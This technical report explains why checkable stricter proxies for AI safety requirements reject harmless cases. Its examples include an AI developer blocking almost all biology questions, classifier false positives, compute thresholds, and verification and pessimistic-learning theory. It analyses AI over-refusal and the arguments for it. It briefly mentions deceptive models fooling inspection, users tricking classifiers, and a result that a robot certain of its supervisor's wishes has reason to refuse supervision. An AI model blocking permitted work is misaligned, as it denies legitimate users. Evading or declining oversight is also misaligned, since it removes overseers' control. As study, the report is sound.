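# Checkable stricter proxies for safety requirements and the over-caution they cause

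## Replacing a safety requirement with a stricter one that can be checked

Many requirements for AI systems cannot be tested directly. A developer may want a chatbot to give no real help to anyone building a weapon, or a robot never to cause serious damage, but have no procedure that determines whether the system meets the requirement. A common remedy is to enforce a different condition that a person or program can test, and that is strict enough that anything satisfying it also satisfies the original requirement. This causes over-caution, because the stricter condition also rules out some harmless behaviour. Engineers who verify software have long worked with this trade-off, which also appears in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), in theoretical work on aligning AI with human intentions, and in the filters around commercial language models.

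In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model that the company judged could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Nobody can reliably tell that person's questions from a medical researcher's. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, knowing that many of them would be harmless. This replaced the requirement to give no real help to a weapons maker with a rule closer to answering no biology questions. In August a retrained filter cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests, which gives some idea of how much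 of the original block the company came to consider unnecessary.

### The intended property, the proxy and the gap

S stands for the intended property, which the developer wants to be true, and A stands for the checkable proxy, which the developer tests and enforces instead. Both are yes-or-no statements about a case x, which can be one request to a chatbot, one action by a robot, or an entire trained network.

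The proxy A is sound if A(x) implies S(x) for every x, so everything that passes has the intended property S. It is complete if S(x) implies A(x) for every x, so everything with the intended property passes. The gap is the set of cases where S is true and A is false.

| | Passes the proxy (A true) | Fails the proxy (A false) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the intended property (S true) | Harmless and allowed | Harmless but blocked: a false positive. These cases make up the gap |
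| Lacks the intended property (S false) | Harmful but allowed: a false negative. Empty if the proxy is sound | Harmful and blocked |

If a proxy were both sound and complete, A and S would agree on every case, so checking A would also check S. A sound, checkable proxy for an uncheckable property must therefore have a gap, meaning that it rejects some safe cases. This doesn't settle how big the gap is or whom it affects.

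Soundness is easy to achieve on its own. A filter that blocks every request is sound because nothing harmful gets through, but its gap is all the harmless traffic. Completeness alone is just as easy, since a filter that blocks nothing never rejects a harmless request. A developer can always make "this check never passes a dangerous case" true by blocking enough harmless cases, so a full description of the check also has to cover the harmless cases it blocks.

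How a developer should combine checks depends on whether they are sound. If two proxies for the same safety requirement are both sound, passing either one guarantees that a case meets the requirement, so the developer can accept any case that passes at least one. The only safe cases rejected are then those that fail both. Requiring cases to pass both would reject more safe cases without adding any safety. If the checks are unsound, requiring both can stop harmful cases that one check alone would miss, but it also rejects more safe cases.

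There is one more place for error to get in. "This request concerns biology" is a condition, while a program's verdict that the request concerns biology is a measurement of that condition, and the measurement can be wrong. A proxy can therefore be sound on paper and leak in use. (The problem is worse for anyone who hopes to certify the goals of an AI model, since a deceptive model might learn to fool the inspection.)

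### Four families of proxy

Most of the proxies that developers and researchers use as stricter substitutes belong to one of four families.

A constraint on actions might keep a robot out of any region where it could not be sure of stopping in time, or let a software agent read files but never delete them. The intended property is about consequences, which nobody can inspect in advance, but a program can check whether an action satisfies the constraint before the agent takes it.

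Refusal rules apply the same idea to what a language model will answer. The developer trains the model to decline certain topics, or adds a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The resulting refusals of requests that the model should have answered are usually called over-refusal.

When a system can only estimate the value of its options, it can use pessimistic reward bounds, comparing the options by a low estimate of their value instead of the best estimate. It would then choose an option valued at 6, give or take 1, over one valued at 8, give or take 4, because the lowest plausible value is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. If both best estimates are right, the system gets 2 less than it could have.

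Sound abstractions come from program verification. The engineer replaces the real system with a simplified model that covers everything the real system can do, plus some things it cannot. If nothing in the model is dangerous, nothing in the real system is either. But the extra behaviour can make a safe system fail the check. For example, if x is any number from 0 to 1, x − x is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each term concludes that the answer lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot certify that the answer stays below one half.

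### Stricter is not the same as correlated

Some checkable conditions tend to go along with the property they stand for but are not stricter than it. The best-known example in AI policy is a threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, notes that European rules presume a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, an AI safety law, sets the threshold at 10^26, according to the National Law Review.

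Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute was the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk and can be quantified. California's law also sets criteria for the state to consider when it updates its definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists simplicity, whether developers can know before training if the law will apply, and verifiability by outsiders. A count of operations meets these criteria reasonably well. They make a condition easy to check, but a condition can meet all of them without implying that anything is safe.

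Let A be "trained with fewer than 10^26 operations" and S be "not capable of large-scale harm". Does A imply S? It does not. *Beyond Training* reports four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, by which a developer can reach frontier capability while staying under the line:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
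- spending an unusually large amount of compute when the model runs, in place of compute spent on training

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against using training compute alone, partly because it has limited predictive power as a proxy for risk. Training compute doesn't reflect how people distribute a model or what they use it for. The report also notes that models for different kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, which makes it hard to see how a single threshold could suit them all.

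A regulator could try to fix this by lowering the threshold. One set below the compute needs of the least demanding dangerous system would be sound in principle, but *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) suggests that it would also catch ordinary workloads. Puri, a researcher at RAND, modelled a set of harmful campaigns (disinformation botnets, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes) on historical cases and estimated the hardware needed to run each one with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten V100 chips, an Nvidia data-centre processor available second-hand, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri then measured a handful of ordinary workloads, including protein structure prediction, call-centre transcription, spam detection and the training of recommendation engines. Each needed more compute than any of the campaigns.

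These figures measure the compute used to run a campaign, not to train its models, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns. Thresholds on training compute still have the same problem wherever harmless cases use more compute than harmful ones. No threshold can then separate the two, and one low enough to catch every harmful case also catches much of the legitimate work. It would also soon start to miss harmful cases, because smaller models keep getting more capable. Across more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the size needed to reach one middling benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

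Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any later training, is a newer candidate of the same kind. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with equal loss could differ a good deal in what they can do.

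A correlated measure can still be useful. *Beyond Training* keeps compute thresholds as a pre-screen, an easy way to choose which models to examine more closely, and a pre-screen can miss some cases if another check can catch them. But a correlated measure cannot support the standard defence of over-caution, that losing some harmless cases is necessary to stop every harmful one. A sound proxy errs only by rejecting harmless cases. A compute threshold also misses harmful ones, and lowering it reduces those misses but flags more harmless models.

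### Proxies that are conservative without being sound

Much of what developers call conservative also makes failures less likely without ruling them out. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss a dangerous request, but according to the same announcement they still "sometimes fail to notice potentially dangerous content", and users can sometimes trick them.

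Suppose, as a simplification, that a classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a cut-off. Widening the margin means lowering the cut-off. For the filter to be sound, every harmful request would have to score above the cut-off, including those deliberately worded to score low, and no one has proved anything like this for a deployed language model. Lowering the cut-off can add false positives but not remove them. How many false negatives it removes depends on where the harmful requests score, which has to be measured.

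Mathematical guarantees hold only under certain conditions. A proof about a simplified model applies to the real system only if the model covers everything the real system can do. A pessimistic bound on reward typically holds with some stated probability, given assumptions about the data behind it. So a proxy called "conservative" may provably imply S, may imply S under stated assumptions, or may only be a setting that a developer has made more cautious, which guarantees nothing about the cases it accepts.

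### What a filter blocks when harm is rare

Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5, and presumably almost all of those requests are harmless. When harm is that rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests. In a hypothetical sample of 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that catches 99 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would block 1,998 harmless ones.

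| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 97,902 | 1,998 | 99,900 |
| Harmful | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 97,903 | 2,097 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,097 blocked requests, 1,998 are harmless, or about 95%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, then the harmless share of what it blocks is

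(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pd].

With p at one in a thousand, better detection barely lowers the harmless share, which would still be 95% if all 100 harmful requests were caught. Reducing the false-positive rate f has a much larger effect. The harmless share would fall to one half if f fell from 2% to about 0.1%, a twentyfold reduction.

The filter blocks 2% of harmless requests, and 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A developer or a critic can quote whichever figure suits them, but neither shows which users have harmless requests blocked. Suppose that 2,097 of the 100,000 requests concern biology and that 99 of those are harmful. A ban on all biology requests would then produce exactly the table above. The average user would hardly notice it, but a biologist would have every question about the subject blocked.

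The filter blocks about 20 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That is a bad tradeoff if the harm is an insulting limerick, but it may be a very good one if the harm is an epidemic. Anthropic justified its many false positives in biology by citing the possibility of catastrophe. The one harmful request that got through also matters to that argument, and it is the hardest entry in the table to observe because it doesn't appear in a log of blocked requests.

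### Kinds of evidence about the gap

Theory can prove that a gap must exist between a safety requirement and its stricter proxy, or bound the loss from pessimism, under explicit assumptions. It cannot show how often ordinary users will encounter the gap. Computation can sometimes measure the gap exactly. For a small enough neural network, an exhaustive method determines which inputs are truly safe, and researchers can compare that answer with what a faster, cruder verifier certifies. In experiments, researchers run an agent with and without a safeguard, or count how often a language model refuses requests they have already judged harmless. Those results depend on the accuracy of the researchers' judgments and apply only to the models and tasks tested.

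Deployed systems provide figures from real use, but the developer usually decides which ones to publish. For instance, an 85% fall in diverted requests gives the size of the change but not the level it started from. Case reports come from people whose legitimate work was stopped by a filter. They can show the effects of one false positive in detail, such as an abandoned experiment, but not how common such cases are.

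## Theory: why a check that never passes an unsafe case rejects some safe ones

The definitions of sound and complete imply that a sound proxy for an uncheckable property rejects some safe cases, but they don't show which properties are uncheckable and which only need a better method. For computer programs, a theorem from the 1950s gives a very broad answer.

### Rice's theorem

In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, as with "never issues a delete command". The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as whether the word "delete" appears in it, which are easy to check. Deciding a property means halting on every program with the right answer, so no procedure that always halts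 can be both sound (never passing a program that lacks the property) and complete (passing every program that has it).

The usual proof starts from an older result of Alan Turing's, that no procedure can determine for every program and input whether the program eventually halts or runs forever. (If there were one, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.) Now suppose someone had a perfect checker for "never issues a delete command". Take any program a and any input i, and write a new program t that does two things in order:

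1. run a on i, discarding anything that a outputs
2. issue a delete command

If a runs forever on i, t never reaches step 2, so t is safe. If a halts, t issues the command. The checker's verdict on t would therefore show whether a halts on i. Since this works for every a and i, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The same argument works for other properties besides deleting. A program that runs forever and outputs nothing either has a given property or lacks it. If step 2 copies the behavior of a program for which the opposite is true, the verdict on t again reveals whether a halts.

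This leaves the designer of an automatic tool three options, according to Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation*: the tool can sometimes run forever, sometimes pass a faulty program, or sometimes raise a false alarm about a correct one. A tool that may run forever doesn't help a developer who needs an answer before release. For example, running t and waiting for a delete command would eventually expose t if it were unsafe, but if t were safe and never stopped, the wait would never end. Passing faulty programs gives up soundness, so a developer who wants a guarantee by a deadline has to accept some false alarms.

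A sound checker that always halts must wrongly reject infinitely many safe programs. If it wrongly rejected only finitely many, someone could give it a list of those programs to accept, and it would then be complete, which is impossible. There is also no best checker of this kind, because making any such checker accept one more safe program that it wrongly rejects gives a slightly better one.

The argument above applies to a method that has to work for every program. Rice noted that special methods exist for particular functions, and language designers can also require programs to be easy to check. Many compilers reject any program with a line that would add a number to a word, even if that line is in a branch that never runs. The programmer then has to rewrite a harmless program, which is usually little extra work.

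The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. If a system has finitely many states, a computer could in principle check them all, but a program with just 100 bytes of memory has more than 10^240 states. For finite systems, including the neural networks that later sections discuss, people have to approximate because exact checking can take too much computation.

### Abstract interpretation

Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, set out a general theory of how to build sound approximations of programs. A complete account of a program would give every value that each variable can take at each line, over all possible runs. Abstract interpretation replaces each of these sets of values with a simpler description that covers it. With intervals as the descriptions, it works like this:

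1. Record an interval for each input, for example x in [0, 1].
2. Carry the intervals through the program line by line, using a rule for each operation that covers every possible result. For subtraction the rule is [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].
3. At a loop, repeat until the intervals stop growing. A counter that rises by one each time round would give [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on without end, so the analysis jumps at some point to "0 or more". This jump is known as widening.
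4. Compare the final intervals with the claim about the program.

These steps keep every value that the program produces, so the method is sound, but they can also add values that the program never produces. A value that violates the claim may therefore indicate a real fault, or the analysis may have added it.

In the earlier example of x − x, with x in [0, 1], the extra values arise because the subtraction rule treats the two terms as unrelated. It allows for 1 − 0 even though x cannot be 1 and 0 at once. The resulting interval, [−1, 1], is too wide to prove the true claim that x − x is at most 0.5.

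One repair is to split the input range. The rule gives [−0.5, 0.5] both for x between 0 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 1, so the two halves together prove the claim. But proving that the answer is at most 0.01 takes 100 pieces, and no finite number of pieces proves that it is exactly 0. With ten inputs cut into 100 pieces each, there would be 10^20 combinations to analyse.

Recording that the two terms are equal works much better, because their difference is then 0 and all of these claims follow. Cousot lists several kinds of abstraction that keep such relations, including octagons, which bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables. These abstractions need more computation than intervals do. A program with 1,000 variables needs 1,000 intervals at each line, but it has almost half a million pairs of variables.

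The false alarm occurred because the intervals left out a fact. It disappeared when the abstraction included that fact, with no change to the program.

### Refinement guided by false alarms

No abstraction can record every relation, so engineers need a way to choose which details to add. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial, uses a simulated vehicle that crosses a 50-by-40 floor at constant speed. It must get within 8 units of a goal while staying more than 5 units from the centre of an obstacle. The tutorial divides each position coordinate and the heading into ten ranges, which makes 1,000 cells. The abstract model has an arrow from cell A to cell B if the vehicle might get from some point in A to some point in B in one step. The model is conservative if every real position and heading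 falls in some cell and every real step has an arrow.

Such a model also contains paths that no vehicle could take. Suppose a vehicle coming from A always lands in the left half of B, but can get from B to C only by starting in the right half. Both arrows are correct, but the path from A through B to C is impossible. Arrows from a cell to itself cause a different false alarm. The cells measure 5 by 4 and the vehicle moves 2.5 units per step, so it can still be in the same cell one step later. The model then includes a path on which the vehicle stays in that cell forever and never reaches the goal.

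Engineers can use these false alarms to decide where the model needs more detail, a procedure called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. A program searches the abstract model for a path that breaks the requirement. If there is none, the real system meets the requirement.
2. If the search finds a path, the engineer or another program tests whether the real system could follow it. If it could, the fault is real.
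3. If it could not, the engineer refines the model enough to remove the path, perhaps by splitting B into halves, and searches again.

The model gains detail only where the proof needs it. In the subtraction example, the false alarm would be the value 1, which comes from setting the first x to 1 and the second to 0. Anyone inspecting it can see that the model is missing the fact that the two terms are equal.

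This loop cannot end with an answer for every program, because it would then be the procedure that Rice proved impossible. The engineer eventually runs out of time, and whatever remains unproved counts as a failure even if it is safe.

### Stricter properties that are easier to prove

A stricter property is often easier to prove, even though it rules out more. A proof by induction shows that a claim holds at the start and that, if it holds at one stage, it holds at the next. A stricter claim requires the prover to show more at each stage, but it also lets the prover assume more about the stage before. For example, adding up the odd numbers in order gives totals of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which all appear to be perfect squares. Knowing only that the total so far is a perfect square isn't enough to prove that the next one is, because adding an odd number to 9 could give 16 or 14. The stricter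 claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n² is enough, because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

*Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)* (Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect in checking hardware designs. A widely used algorithm, IC3, adds conditions to a property until it can be proved by induction. The paper also gives a deliberately artificial example of how much an extra assumption can help. A counter should return to zero at a set limit, but because of a bug it does so only when a request signal is on. The engineer wants to check that the signal is always on and that the counter never passes its limit. Both properties are false. For a 20-bit counter, two standard methods failed to settle them within an hour, because exposing the overrun requires counting all the way up to the limit.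 Checking each property on the assumption that the other had held up to that point took 0.02 seconds. Under that assumption, a single step of induction proves that the counter stays within its limit, and the check shows that the signal property fails first.

Engineers use stricter properties in a similar way for systems that move continuously. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Lamperski (2014) look for a function B that is zero or negative wherever the system can start, positive everywhere dangerous, and never increasing as the system moves. B then stays at or below zero, so the system never reaches danger. Keeping B at or below zero is stricter than staying out of danger, but a computer can often check the three conditions with algebra, without tracing any path. *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates* calls the method "sound but incomplete". If a search through, say, polynomials of a given degree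 finds no suitable B, the system may still be safe.

A proxy therefore rejects a safe system only if the system lacks the stricter property, however strict that property is. The sums of odd numbers have the stricter property, so requiring it loses nothing there. When a safe system lacks the property, designers can sometimes change the system so that it passes, for instance by adding a shield that overrides an agent's risky actions.

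### Allowing a small chance of failure

So far the requirement has been that something never happens. Engineers often accept a small risk instead and write the requirement as a chance constraint, which caps the probability of failure. Suppose we want to find the least capacity for a power line that serves 100 machines and may overload at most 1% of the time. Each machine draws between 0 and 1 unit, 0.5 on average, independently of the others.

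An engineer who knows that every load is uniform, meaning all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, can calculate the probability that the total exceeds a limit almost exactly. The total has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 2.89, and it exceeds 56.7 about 1% of the time. But the calculation can become very hard if the loads merely count with different weights. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, points out that no fast algorithm can then compute such a probability to high precision unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

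The remedy is a "safe tractable approximation", which is a sound proxy in this report's terms. It is a set of conditions that a computer can check efficiently and that guarantee the chance constraint is met. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) build such proxies by starting with a function that is 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise, then replacing it with a smooth function that is never smaller. For the power line, one such function is e^(s(T − C)), where T is the total load, C is the capacity and s is any positive number. It is above 1 whenever the line overloads and above 0 otherwise, so its average is at least the probability of an overload.

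Because the loads are independent, that average splits into a product with one factor per machine. The range and mean of a load are enough to put a ceiling on its factor, whatever the rest of its distribution looks like. Choosing the best s then gives Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities:

probability of overload ≤ e^(−2(C − 50)²/100).

The right-hand side falls to 1% when C is about 65.2. An engineer can therefore certify a line of that capacity knowing only the range and mean of each load and that the loads are independent. If the engineer knows only the ranges, the line needs a capacity of 100, because every machine might draw 1 unit all the time.

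| What the engineer knows | Capacity for 100 machines | Capacity for 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Independent loads, each uniform | 56.7 | 5,067 |
| Independent loads, range and mean of each | 65.2 | 5,152 |
| Range of each load only | 100 | 10,000 |

The machines are the same in every row. A 60-unit line is safe if the loads are uniform, but an engineer who knows only their range and mean would have to reject it. Some of that caution comes from the inequality, which is not tight, but most of it comes from not knowing the distribution. Each factor is largest for a load that is always at one end of its range, here 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hundred machines like that need a capacity of 62, so at least 5.3 of the 8.5 extra units come from not knowing the distribution, and a better inequality could remove at most 3.2.

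Knowing the means helps more as the number of machines grows. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that the advantage over a worst-case rule grows roughly as the square root of the number of independent quantities. In the table, the reserve above the average load grows a hundredfold under the worst-case rule, from 50 to 5,000, but only tenfold under Hoeffding's inequality, from about 15 to 152.

Most of this benefit depends on the loads being independent. If they might rise and fall together, they could all be at 1 half the time, and the line would again need a capacity of 100 even though the engineer knows every mean. Nemirovski calls independence the "actual bottleneck" in applying the method. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence may certify a line that overloads far more than 1% of the time.

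Nemirovski and Shapiro also measured the loss in a toy investment problem. They divided one dollar among cash and 64 risky assets, aiming for the highest profit target that the portfolio would miss at most 5% of the time. Their exponential method found a portfolio with a target of 5.86 cents, while the best possible target was at most 7.99 cents. The portfolio missed its target in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, so most of the permitted risk went unused. A rule that allowed no risk would have kept everything in cash and earned nothing.

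They then recovered part of the loss by setting the method's risk limit to 30% and checking by simulation that the true risk stayed below 5%. The profit rose to 6.89 cents, and the portfolio fell short in 4.3% of simulations. However, the guarantee now came from a statistical test, set to be 99.9% reliable, instead of a proof. Such a test is also practical only when the permitted risk is fairly large, because measuring rare failures takes a huge number of simulations.

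### Real cases and real requirements

Rice's theorem implies that a sound checker wrongly rejects infinitely many programs, but these could all be programs that nobody would ever write. Cousot notes that industry has used sound analysers with very few or no false alarms on particular families of programs. Another sound checker could reject a pattern that appears in half of all real code. Theorems of this kind don't establish how common wrongful rejections are in practice, so measuring them requires running the checker on real cases and counting the safe ones it rejects.

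A proof also covers only the property someone wrote down, in the model someone built. Peper and colleagues warn that a proof may not hold for the real system if the model leaves out some of the system's possible states or steps, if someone deletes awkward paths without justification, or if the requirement is translated so loosely that meeting it in the model no longer means meeting it in reality. Even their vehicle example has a small mismatch of this kind, because the distance rule applies only once per step. A vehicle driving straight could be just over 5 units from the obstacle's centre at two successive steps and pass within 4.85 units in between.

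Requiring 5.16 units at every step would fix this but would also reject a few more safe routes. The fix is possible because distance has an exact definition, whereas "gives no real help to a weapons maker" has no definition that a program could apply. A developer who wants to prove anything about that requirement must first write a formal substitute for it, and must judge without a proof whether the substitute forbids the right answers.

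## Theory: acting on pessimistic estimates of reward and harm

The methods in the previous section start from a full description of a program or machine. A learning agent usually has only data, so it can estimate the results of its actions but not prove them. Its designer can make it cautious by having it choose actions based on low estimates of reward or high estimates of harm.

### Lower confidence bounds

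Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that action A has averaged 0.60 over 400 trials while action B has averaged 0.75 over 4. A lower confidence bound subtracts a penalty from each average, and the penalty is larger when there are fewer trials. One version comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the capacity of the power line. After n independent trials, the true mean is at least

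average − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting δ to 5% gives these scores:

| | Trials | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Action B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

A pessimistic agent chooses A. If B's average is accurate, the agent gives up 0.15 by doing so. B's bound would pass 0.54 after 34 trials at the same average, but an agent that keeps choosing A never runs those trials.

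Choosing by the plain average can also go wrong, because some action may have a high average by luck, and this becomes more likely as the number of options grows. Suppose 20 actions each give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and each is tried four times. Each has a true value of 0.50, but the chance that at least one averages 0.75 or more is above 99.9%. An agent that goes by averages would almost always prefer one of these lucky actions to A. The penalty prevents this, because even an action that gave 1 in all four trials scores only 0.39.

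An agent that can tolerate mistakes while experimenting adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. B then looks attractive because the agent knows little about it, so the agent tries B and learns more about it.

### What pessimism costs when the data are fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from records that already exist, such as hospital files or logs of human driving, and cannot try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the lower confidence bound to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards:

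1. Starting at the last step of the task, estimate the reward of each action in each situation.
2. Subtract a penalty, written Γ, that reflects how little data there is on that action in that situation.
3. Choose the action with the highest penalised value.
4. Treat that value as the worth of reaching the situation, and repeat for the step before.

The theorem requires penalties large enough that, with high probability, no estimate anywhere is off by more than its penalty. When that holds, the reward lost compared with the best possible policy is at most

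2 × (the sum of Γ over all steps, averaged over the paths that the best policy would take).

The reason is easiest to see with a single step. The chosen action's true value is at least its penalised value, which is at least the best action's penalised value because the agent picks the action with the highest one. The best action's penalised value is at most 2Γ below its true value, because the estimate may be too low by up to Γ and the agent subtracts another Γ.

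The penalties for actions A and B are 0.07 and 0.74 if they must hold for both actions and in both directions at once, again with 95% probability. The agent then loses at most 0.15 if A is the better action and at most 1.48 if B is, though the second bound is uninformative because rewards only go up to 1.

The penalties on other actions don't appear in the bound. A dataset can have few records on a thousand bad treatments without weakening the guarantee, even though each of those treatments could mislead an agent that relies on averages. Having too few records on the best treatment does weaken it, and no algorithm can fully make up for that. Jin and colleagues prove that in one class of tasks, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, their method comes within a limited factor of the best guarantee any method could offer. If the data cover the best policy well, the loss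 shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded runs, so halving the loss takes four times as many runs.

The agent's pessimism depends partly on how the designer calculates the penalty. Hoeffding's version allows for the widest possible spread of outcomes. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review, calls this overly pessimistic and describes a penalty based on the variance in the data. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the main part of this penalty is about a tenth of Hoeffding's.

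This agent always picks one of its listed options, however bad they look, so it can do nothing only if the designer lists inaction as an option. How cautious it is depends on the probability with which the penalties must hold. The penalties can be far too small if the true environment doesn't fit the assumed form. For instance, if the features are wrong, the penalties shrink as data accumulate but the resulting error doesn't.

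### An agent that defers to a mentor

Adding the penalty to encourage exploration works only if the agent can recover from a bad experiment. Nearly all of learning theory assumes that it can, according to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). An agent that must never make a fatal mistake cannot explore freely, but if it doesn't explore, it may never correct a wrong estimate of action B. One possible solution is to have someone else explore.

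Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent of this kind. It holds a set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions, and gives each a weight according to how probable it is. A setting β, between 0 and 1, controls its caution. At each step the agent:

1. lists its models from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds β
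2. finds, for each plan, the lowest reward that any listed model predicts
3. picks the plan whose lowest predicted reward is highest
4. hands the decision to a mentor, such as a human, if even that reward is zero or if a randomised comparison suggests that the mentor would do much better

Take a delivery robot that could use a shortcut over a bridge or stay on a familiar road worth 0.5 under every model.

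| Model of the bridge | Weight | Reward from the shortcut | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| Slightly worn | 0.07 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Close to collapse | 0.03 | 0 | 60% |

With β at 0.95, the robot considers only the first two models. The shortcut's worst case is 0.8, so the robot crosses. With β at 0.99, it considers all three, so the worst case is 0 and it stays on the road. Averaged over the robot's beliefs, the shortcut is worth about 0.87, so if those beliefs are accurate, the extra caution lowers the average value of a trip by 0.37.

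In the randomised comparison, the robot draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, and defers if the mentor's predicted reward exceeds the robot's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. Suppose it draws the world-model in which the bridge is sound and a model in which the mentor would cross. The difference is 0.4, so if the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the robot defers one time in five. Each time the mentor crosses safely, the model in which the bridge collapses loses weight, and after enough crossings the robot will cross without deferring.

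Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They give no limit on how long this takes.

Their safety result covers any event E that a program of limited complexity could recognise, even if the designers never thought of it. The probability that the agent ever causes E before it has happened is at most

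(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial weight of the true model. The number c is the relative weight of a "twin" model that agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the twin predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough to keep the twin on the list, every plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or defers.

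The formula can require extreme caution. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter argue that w is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the agent could learn by watching the mentor act alone for a while. Even if that raised w to 0.5, β would have to be at least 0.999995.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. In effect, the designer has replaced "never cause a catastrophe" with "never be the first to cause anything". The designer no longer has to define catastrophe, but the stricter rule also excludes harmless new events, such as an untried cure. The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar situations. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the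 time, however high β is.

This protection requires the true model to be in the set. If it isn't, the twins may be missing too, and the agent can become confident in a wrong model under which a disastrous plan looks rewarding. The protection also fails if the mentor causes a disaster.

### Newer results on asking for help

More recent work replaces "eventually" with rates. It measures performance by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with some benchmark policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret and number of questions are both sublinear, meaning that their averages per step shrink towards zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. If the number of questions grew as the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask about 100 in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in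 its first million. The algorithm relies on transferring knowledge between similar states, so an answer about a safe situation could mislead the agent in a dangerous one that looks similar.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent closer to Cohen and Hutter's design. The agent hands control to a mentor when uncertainty among its hypotheses makes optimising risky. The paper proves that the agent has sublinear regret relative to the best of several mentors, and that its own optimising will not trigger any given simple event before a mentor does. It leaves open how to compute an approximation of the agent and how to stop the agent from building unsafe successors.

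Deferring can be the worse choice even when a mentor is available. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses a game between a robot and a human supervisor. Deferring is always optimal if the robot is unsure what a perfectly rational supervisor wants, but never optimal if the robot knows exactly what the supervisor wants and the supervisor sometimes errs. Real people do err, so a robot that maximises their preferences has a reason to accept supervision only while it is uncertain what those preferences are.

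### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which is cautious without needing a set of hypotheses. It starts from a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each possible action. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random, according to the base distribution, from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of following the base distribution.

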